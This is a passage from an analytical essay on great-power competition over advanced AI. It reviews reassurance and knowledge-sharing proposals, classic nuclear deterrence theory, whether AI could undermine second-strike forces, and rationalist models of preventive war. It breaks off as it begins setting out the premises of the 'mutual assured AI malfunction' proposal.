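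The case is therefore strongest against a rival that is already racing and will not stop whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do in that situation, which they think is unrealistic because the rival's decision depends partly on what it sees the other side doing. In 2025 they didn't believe that a race had begun, and noted that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were open for anyone to download. If they were right, an American race could raise the 20 percent in the example above. But it is hard to know by how much, and a government that guesses wrong about a determined rival may be unable to correct its mistake.

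### What a leading state could show

A leader that goes ahead anyway might try to reassure its rivals about what it will do afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, and perhaps under a different president.

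A public promise works because breaking it would damage a government's reputation. But if an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and its reputation at 10, it would make the promise, wait and then break it. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked in the meantime, and will spend just as readily. Kydd's approach fails here because later domination is worth so much more to an aggressive government than the concession.

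Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that a state can avoid only by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back by force.

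Legal limits would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

They also argue, more hopefully, that rivals will be uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a 16 percent chance of domination. If a war to prevent domination would be a tenth as bad for China as domination itself, attacking makes sense when that chance is above 10 percent. Measures that halved the 80 percent estimate would lower the chance of domination to 8 percent, below the threshold for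 attacking. Partial reassurance can therefore be useful, although it would do little to sway a government that was already certain it would be dominated.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival benefits for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its ordinary AI discoveries and the lagging state gives up pursuing a transformative breakthrough. If either side breaks the deal, both race.

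A leading state can sometimes get a rival to stop racing by sharing knowledge when offering money would fail. If the leader only pays cash, its technical lead keeps growing until the rival is no longer a threat, and then it can stop paying. The rival expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the rival could always start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

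When ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep competing, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A state that is one behind prefers to race for the breakthrough, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer thinks sharing is worthwhile. Lower stakes can rule out the deal altogether. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1, the state behind would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader won't share at any gap because it has less to fear from a race.

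They compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American-Soviet draft offered little in return for restraint. Other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected, and the superpowers added guarantees of peaceful nuclear cooperation. This fits the model, but the historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a trade, because the United States had made no firm commitment to help and also shared technology with countries outside the treaty. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb.

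For the United States and China, the main obstacle to the deal may be that it restrains only the state that is behind. China would have to accept that the United States will reach the breakthrough first, in exchange for useful technology until then. In the model, this trade is attractive when the breakthrough is probably many discoveries away. If Chinese leaders expect it within a few years, they would get very little in return for giving up the race.

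## Nuclear deterrence, and whether AI could undo it

Much of the case for racing assumes that a state with superintelligence could impose its will on everyone else. But Russia and China can destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, and the United States can destroy theirs. A lead in AI would be decisive among these three only if it removed that threat or made it too weak to matter.

### Brodie and the purpose of armed forces

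J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own, and even the winner would suffer far more destruction than Germany had in losing the Second World War. The American military had until then existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

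He thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. But if a state could use the bomb without suffering retaliation, the bomb would encourage aggression, so the first task of American defence policy was to make sure the country could hit back after an attack.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

By the late 1950s many politicians and commentators thought this ability came automatically with the bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had counted the bombers that existed before a Soviet attack, not those that would survive it. Even if the bombers were kept far apart in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in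 a million.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter, who had led the RAND study of bomber bases, listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. The table shows how many of 100 bombers would clear each hurdle, using invented percentages.

| Hurdle | Share that clears it | Bombers left |
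|---|---|---|
| Stay ready in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents | 90% | 90 |
| Survive the enemy's attack | 30% | 27 |
| Receive the order to retaliate | 80% | 22 |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | 80% | 17 |
| Get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | 50% | 9 |
| Destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation | 80% | 7 |

Seven hydrogen bombs would still be a catastrophe. But Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered well after losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, so its leaders might accept heavy losses if they thought not attacking would be even worse.

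A weapon that does well at one hurdle often does badly at another. Submarines are hard to find but also hard to reach by radio. Small missiles are easy to move around but can't carry many decoys. The enemy can also raise the hurdles, for example by building shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that it would take about 60 if they had strong ones.

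Wohlstetter was too pessimistic about the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union turned out to have only a few missiles that could reach the United States. His list of what a retaliatory force must be able to do has held up better. AI could help an attacker find more of the force's weapons before they are launched, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down more of the weapons that are launched.

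### Denial and punishment

Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) distinguished deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the likely retaliation look too damaging. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, the same weapons served equally well to deter an attack and to fight it off until long-range bombers and nuclear weapons changed this.

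Suppose a province is worth 100 to an attacker, an invasion would bring losses of 20, and the chance of success is 80 percent. The attacker can expect a net gain of 60. If the defender builds fortifications that cut the chance of success to 10 percent, the attacker can expect a net loss of 10. The defender could instead leave the border as it is and threaten nuclear retaliation that would inflict losses of 1,000. Even if the attacker sees only a 10 percent chance that the defender would retaliate, the expected net loss is 40.

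Punishment requires few resources in this example because it does so much damage. However, fortifications are still useful if deterrence fails, while retaliation would gain the defender nothing and probably bring more destruction. An attacker may therefore doubt that the defender would retaliate.

### Threats that leave something to chance

If Soviet troops had seized West Berlin, the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities, but it would probably have lost its own in return. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that even if a state can't believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, it can still threaten to create a risk of one.

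Suppose you refuse to row a boat, and your companion threatens to tip it over and drown you both. You probably wouldn't believe the threat. But if your companion starts rocking the boat, you may pick up the oars, because it could tip over even if neither of you wants that.

Governments can raise the risk of nuclear war by sending troops, putting bombers on alert or fighting a small war. If a confrontation carries a 2 percent risk of nuclear war each week, the risk over ten weeks is about 18 percent, and either side can end the confrontation by giving way. Schelling thought of the brink of war as a curved slope on which people may slip, rather than a cliff edge where they can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Such a slip was possible during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the crews of American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface,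 not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The threat works only because the danger is real, so a government that relies on it often enough should expect a disaster eventually. Schelling also warned against taking comfort from a crisis that ended well, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

### The fear of surprise attack

Two governments might also go to war because each fears the other is about to strike. Schelling's example is a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other will. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked whether each side's fear could increase the other's until two rational governments went to war.

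Let avoiding war be worth 1 to each state. Striking alone is worth *h*, being struck while holding back is worth −*h*, and if both strike at once, each gets 0. There is also a chance *P* that the rival will attack for no good reason, for instance through madness or a mistake. A state that waits gets 1 if no attack comes and −*h* if one does, so waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A state that strikes gets *h* if its rival was holding back and 0 if it wasn't, so striking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better when

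P < 1 − h

The table shows how this changes with the advantage of striking first.

| Chance of an unprovoked attack | Modest advantage (h = 0.5) | Large advantage (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait (0.93 against 0.48) | Wait (0.91 against 0.86) |
| 20% | Wait (0.70 against 0.40) | Strike (0.72 against 0.62) |
| 60% | Strike (0.20 against 0.10) | Strike (0.36 against −0.14) |

In every cell, both states would prefer no war. But when the advantage of striking first is large, a sane government will attack if it believes there is a 20 percent chance that a madman or an accident will launch the other side's weapons.

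To Schelling's surprise, the fears in this model did not build on each other. If *P* is below the limit for both states, both can see that neither has a reason to strike. If it is above the limit for one, that state will strike, the other foresees this, and both attack at once. The spiral appeared only when he added warning systems that make mistakes. A frightened government will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms. Its rival then has more reason to be frightened and does the same.

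Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. To achieve it, Schelling wanted to give protecting weapons priority over protecting people. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, because it can limit retaliation, while a missile that can only destroy cities does not. Each side should therefore want the other's retaliatory weapons to be safe from attack.

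### Whether nuclear weapons changed world politics

Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that mutual vulnerability had transformed statecraft. Neither superpower could protect its people by defeating the other's army, so neither could win a major war in the old sense. Jervis therefore expected peace between them, few serious crises and little change to the status quo by force. Having more warheads than the other side would bring little political benefit. Disputes would tend to go to the side that cared more about the issue and was willing to run more risk.

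In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, James Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but it could destroy some of an invader's cities, so even a country that AI had made enormously rich could not safely conquer it.

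In a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better", Waltz argued that if even a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, the gradual spread of nuclear weapons should make wars rarer. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, and in 1995 they published a book-length debate. Sagan's main objection was that the weapons belong to military organisations, which have their own routines and interests and don't always do what a sensible government would want.

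His research on American accidents supplied much of the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove onto the runway in time to stop them.

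Waltz and Sagan could both find support in the 1999 fighting at Kargil. Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. India drove them back but kept its own troops on its side of the line, as Waltz would have predicted. But Pakistan's generals may have attacked because they thought nuclear weapons would protect them from a larger war. Snyder had described this problem in 1965, and scholars now call it the stability-instability paradox. Sagan's argument seems stronger, since a single nuclear war could do more harm than all the smaller wars the weapons had prevented.

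### States that kept trying to escape

The superpowers kept competing after each was able to retaliate, although they could have stopped if vulnerability was inescapable. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green describes how American governments from Nixon to Carter bought more accurate missiles and planned how to fight a nuclear war. They did not think the stalemate was permanent, and they hoped better technology would bring political gains.

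Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that states could escape the stalemate. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found a good chance that it would destroy every Russian long-range nuclear weapon. In 2017 they calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent. Hiding weapons was not always safe either, because the US Navy secretly followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War.

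Jervis knew that American planners looked for ways to win a nuclear war, and he thought they were being illogical. His criticism addresses their planning but not the evidence that retaliatory forces can become vulnerable. Ordinary engineering had made some of them vulnerable long before modern AI. Still, no president ever tried a first strike, even when the United States had its best chance of success, perhaps because failure would have meant losing cities.

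### How AI might find hidden weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays argued for racing, thinks superintelligence could take away a rival's nuclear deterrent. He argues that better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could get close enough to sabotage weapons on land. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes how AI might pick out a submarine from slight changes in water temperature or traces of its wake. AI could also search a constant stream of images for missiles that move by road or rail.

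*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service.

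Magnetic sensors made from superconductors are extremely sensitive to metal hulls. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would make these sensors more practical at sea, and researchers are using AI to look for such materials. According to the OpenAI paper, there was no known confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026. The paper assumes the tenfold speed-up to show what is at stake and does not forecast whether or when it will happen.

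Fearon doubts that any of this would make a first strike reliable, because so many things have to go right at once. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers. If it has a 99 percent chance with each and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all of them. At 99.9 percent, that rises to 90 percent. That difference could decide whether the attacker loses a city, but nobody can measure the chance per launcher that precisely, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. A very capable AI could run better simulations, but its operators would have trouble telling whether the simulations were right.

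The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Commanders can use decoys and choose patrol routes by flipping a coin, which even a very intelligent AI couldn't predict without more information. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) examines whether AI would make a first strike possible, emphasizes deception. AI could put fake objects into satellite images, and the Modern War Institute essay suggests underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's behaviour.

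To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many kinds of sensor. According to Fearon, Geist also makes the stronger claim, based on theoretical computer science, that this problem may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. Such results usually show that a method can't solve every case exactly, and they often depend on unproved assumptions. An attacker doesn't need that, so a good approximation in the actual ocean might be enough. The argument from decoys seems safer, because it depends only on whether the defender can add false targets faster than the attacker can rule them out.

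Randomisation also protects submarines less than it first appears to. It makes a submarine's future route unpredictable, but a drone that is already following the submarine doesn't need to predict the route. The United States followed Soviet submarines without knowing their orders in advance. Although an attacker can't test a whole first strike, it can practise tracking for years in peacetime and find out how often it loses contact.

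### Command systems

An attacker might try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Fearon thinks states can prevent this by isolating their command systems from outside networks and by using printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable a command system only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

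Isolating computers from the internet has failed to protect them before. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, reached isolated machines, probably on a USB drive. But a state can reduce its need for communication. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the submarines carry the letters in a safe.

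Other countries have chosen automatic methods. The Modern War Institute essay reports that Russia has kept Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes down launch authority if an attack has cut off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Measures like these make retaliation more likely after a real attack, but also after a false alarm, which caused the spiral in Schelling's model.

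### Missile defence

AI might also help to shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. The United States studied the economics of missile defence in the 1960s, according to *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of Kent, the Air Force general who led the study. The study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American defence for less than the defence cost to build, which helped persuade the government to rely on secure retaliation.

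An imperfect defence can be useful if a first strike has already destroyed most of the missiles. The table assumes 200 warheads, each with an equal and independent chance of getting through.

| Destroyed before launch | Shot down afterwards | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |

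An attacker with this much success would still face about a one-in-five chance of losing a city. Brodie would probably have called that a good chance of retaliation. A government that expected an attack within hours might still think striking first was its best option.

Fearon's main reply is that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A state that feared for its deterrent could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, he notes, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

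These alternatives make it much harder to believe that AI could end nuclear vulnerability for good. Some of them would also make the world more dangerous. For example, a bomb hidden in a foreign city is hard to guard and could start a war if the police found it.

### What if AI could do anything?

Anyone can counter these measures by imagining a more powerful AI, which might manipulate the officers who run an isolated command system or find every bomb a country has smuggled in. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect anyone, and the only rational course would be to destroy all research on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much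 power.

This is a good argument against people who use unlimited capabilities to justify a race. It doesn't show that the capabilities are unlikely, because a danger can be real even if a policy is useless against it. Fearon concedes this about mind control, which he isn't sure anyone could do anything about.

Fearon's case is more convincing when he names limits that apply to any intelligence. An AI can't use information it doesn't have, and a better sensor design has no effect until someone builds thousands of the sensors and puts them in the sea, which would give a rival time to notice and respond. But responding is slow too, since governments plan submarines decades ahead. Pruet and colleagues worry that uncertainty about AI makes expensive preparations look premature until it is too late to make them. Fearon's argument therefore fits a large nuclear power with several kinds of weapon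 and some years of warning. It is less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal, or if one state gets far ahead in a short time.

Even if he is right about what AI can do, leaders may believe otherwise, as leaders in 1914 misjudged their own weapons. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about two governments that fear each other in a crisis. In Schelling's model, if new tracking technology led both governments to raise their estimate of *h* from 0.5 to 0.9, the perceived chance of an unprovoked attack that they could tolerate would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent, whether or not the technology worked.

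## Why an expected shift in power can lead to attack

War is expensive, so two governments that knew how a war between them would end could both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. He thought most of the usual explanations didn't answer this question. For example, anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why the state would fight for what it could get by negotiating.

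### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *cA* and *cB*. A can then expect *p* − *cA* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *cB*. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

p − cA and p + cB

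If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. This range exists even if one side is much stronger, although the weaker side gets less. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

### Bluffs and indivisible prizes

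The two sides may fail to find this range because each knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Suppose A can't tell whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and thinks the higher cost is 60 percent likely. If A demands 0.7, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give in if its cost is 0.3 and fight if it is 0.1. The larger demand is worth 0.74 to A on average, more than the 0.7 it could get for certain, so a rational government would make the larger demand and run a 40 percent risk of war.

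B could tell A that war would do it little harm. But B would say this however much harm it expected, so A has no reason to believe it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, but mainly because it creates a real danger of war.

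States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses, but it couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

If secrets about military strength often caused wars, leaders facing a stubborn rival would sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought, but Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case. Leaders may more often disagree about their chances because war is hard to predict, even for people with the same information. People could easily disagree about AI for the same reason.

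States may also fight over something that seems impossible to divide, such as a throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would be king of Spain. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that two states could avoid war even over a prize they can't divide. If state A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could hold a lottery that gives A the prize 60 percent of the time. Both would have the same odds as in a war, without the destruction. But the loser might fight anyway. By the same reasoning, even if only one state could have a decisive lead in AI, others could accept a share of the benefits if they could rely on the winner to hand it over.

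### When a promise will not last

A commitment problem arises when a state can't bind itself to keep a promise once its power or incentives change. It can lead to a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

Suppose A is rising and B is declining. There are two periods, each with a prize worth 1, and a war in the first period decides who gets both prizes. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in the second. In the second period, A makes an offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

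If B fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning both prizes, so it expects 1.4 minus its war cost. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first prize in the first period. By the second period, B's chance of winning has fallen to 30 percent, so A only has to offer it 0.3 minus its war cost. Waiting is worth at most 1.3 minus that cost, which is less than B expects from fighting now, so B attacks. The table shows the result for different increases in A's power if war costs each side 0.1.

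| A's later chance of winning | Most B can get by waiting | What B expects from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Peace is possible |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | B is indifferent |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | B attacks |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | B attacks |

In the top row, A can keep the peace by giving B at least 0.9 of the first prize. When A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, even the whole first prize isn't enough. Both sides would be better off with a deal that gave B all of the first prize and 0.35 of the second than with a war now. But once A is stronger, it can offer B only 0.2 of the second prize, and B would do no better by fighting.

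This example differs from the security dilemma because nobody has misjudged anyone's strength or motives. B attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears that A will attack it. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

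A rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, a practice called compensation. Stafford and Trager's proposal that an AI leader share its discoveries is similar. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments. This would address the problem directly, but how AGI could do it remains to be shown.

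The First World War partly fits this explanation. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not convincingly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down over Serbia. He therefore thinks the expected shift made them more willing to risk war but was not its only cause. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* objects more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance.

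### Large, fast shifts

Powell found a condition that covers preventive war and two other commitment problems. Because war is wasteful, giving each state exactly what it could get by fighting now would leave a surplus, which the states can use to make peace more attractive than war. If what the rising state could win by force grows by more than this surplus in a single period, it cannot credibly promise enough to satisfy its rival. A slow rise is safer because the rising state can make concessions along the way.

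An advantage from striking first creates a similar shift, because a state that negotiates gives the other the chance to attack first. In the first example, A wins 60 percent of the time. If attacking first raises either state's chance of winning by 15 points, A needs at least 0.65 of the prize to keep the peace and B needs at least 0.45, which together exceed the whole prize.

States also face this problem when they bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A deal that transferred advanced AI chips could raise the same fear.

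In the two-period example, B's war cost made no difference, because a costly war also weakened B's position in later bargaining. Powell's version treats the cost differently. War destroys a fraction *d* of everything the states could share from then on, so an early war wastes more than a late one. If A's chance of winning is about to rise by *D*, and both states care about the distant future, B attacks when

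D(1 − d) > d

For a rise of 0.4, B attacks only if war would destroy less than about 29 percent of what is at stake. Since *D* can't be more than 1, no shift is large enough to make B attack if war would destroy more than half. A full nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than that, unless leaders thought living under the other's domination was worse than destruction. But sabotaging a data centre might destroy very little, so the model is much less reassuring about covert attacks than about open war.

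Powell also describes a state that can deter its rival but can't afford to do so forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The United States did not attack, so leaders can resist the pressure that an expected shift in power creates.

### What leaders believe about AI

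In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could create pressure for a preventive attack. They find that such an attack is most likely when leaders expect a large shift in power, think their rival is hostile and believe that the gains from using force would outweigh the losses.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes a conclusion about which beliefs are most dangerous. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever reaches it first will keep the benefits. The last belief matters because a state that expects to catch up soon has much less reason to attack.

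China may be such a state. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy their work and put it to better use. Attacking those companies would then destroy work that China hoped to copy.

All of these conditions concern what leaders believe. If China's leaders think the American chance of winning a future war will rise to 0.7, they may attack even if that chance would have risen only to 0.5. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, but his argument won't prevent such an attack unless China's leaders accept it.

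Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Policymakers need to know if AI is about to become very powerful, but convincing them of this could make an attack more likely. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. The advice seems sensible but hard to put into practice, because AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate to attract investors, and they have a much larger voice in the discussion than the US government.

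A government that wanted to attack would also have to decide when. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that there is no obvious threshold for attacking a rival's AI programme and that intelligence on its progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. This should make a cautious leader hesitate, but a frightened leader could conclude that clear evidence would come too late to act on.

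### Whether a slow or a fast transition is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same RAND collection, argues that the years before AGI arrives are the most dangerous, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. A faster transition would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could observe one another's test results and use of computing power. Once AGI arrived, rivals could use it to simulate a crisis and see how the other side might react to a blockade or sanctions.

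Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger is that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. The Cold War rivals, by contrast, had years to develop ways of talking to each other and ideas such as mutual assured destruction. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

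Brundage says competition already leads companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies that had sometimes held back new models for months were giving outside testers only days or weeks.

Kreps and Brundage also expect different timelines. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If they are right, the long, uncertain period that worries Kreps may be shorter than she assumed, whatever governments do.

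In Fearon's terms, Kreps is mostly concerned with private information, while Brundage's fear of a first strike is closer to a commitment problem. Transparency would help with private information, but in the two-period example B attacked even though it knew exactly how strong A would become. Learning more about a rival can even make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became willing to fight as it grew more certain.

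Brundage's argument is therefore the stronger one, at least if AGI would produce a large shift in power. If the shift would be small, a longer period of confusion could well be the greater risk. A very fast transition might also leave a rival no time to organise an attack, but a government that expected this would have a reason to attack earlier.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme into protecting it, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Each changes a different number in the two-period example, where B expected 1.3 from attacking and 1.2 from waiting. The table shows how a modest change in any of these numbers could prevent the attack.

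| Approach | Example | Effect on B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Harden, hide or duplicate data centres | Its chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so attacking is worth 1.1 | It is expensive, and the attacker can choose an unprotected target |
| Threaten | Promise to retaliate | The cost of attacking rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so attacking is worth 1.1 | An attacker that expects to stay hidden may not care |
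| Reassure | Share technology or be open about research | It expects 0.4 later instead of 0.2, so waiting is worth 1.4 | The rival may not believe the promise will last |

These approaches can undermine one another. A country could leave its data centres exposed so that its rival felt able to punish bad behaviour, but it would give up protection by doing so. Sharing AI technology might make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. The missiles and cyber tools needed for retaliation can look like preparations for war. A country might even try to protect itself by destroying its rival's weapons before they were used, which would be hard to combine with reassurance and might start the war it was meant to prevent.

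Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Spare computing capacity makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone, though companies may resist paying for it. The ability to trace attacks makes the threat of retaliation more believable, which is especially valuable for deterring sabotage that the attacker hopes to deny.

Building on this idea, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI or slowing it down, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. This strategy would be useful whether AGI turns out to be decisive or disappointing. But it would do little to reassure Chinese leaders who feared the terms the United States might impose after reaching AGI, and they might attack sooner if they expected American defences to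 keep improving.

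## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Some strategists want to use the fear of a preventive attack as a deterrent. If every government expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, perhaps none would make one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies largely on this hope and is the fullest application of deterrence theory to AI so far. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

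### The prediction and the advice

The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could probably dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival governments will realise this in time, and no promise of peaceful use will satisfy them.
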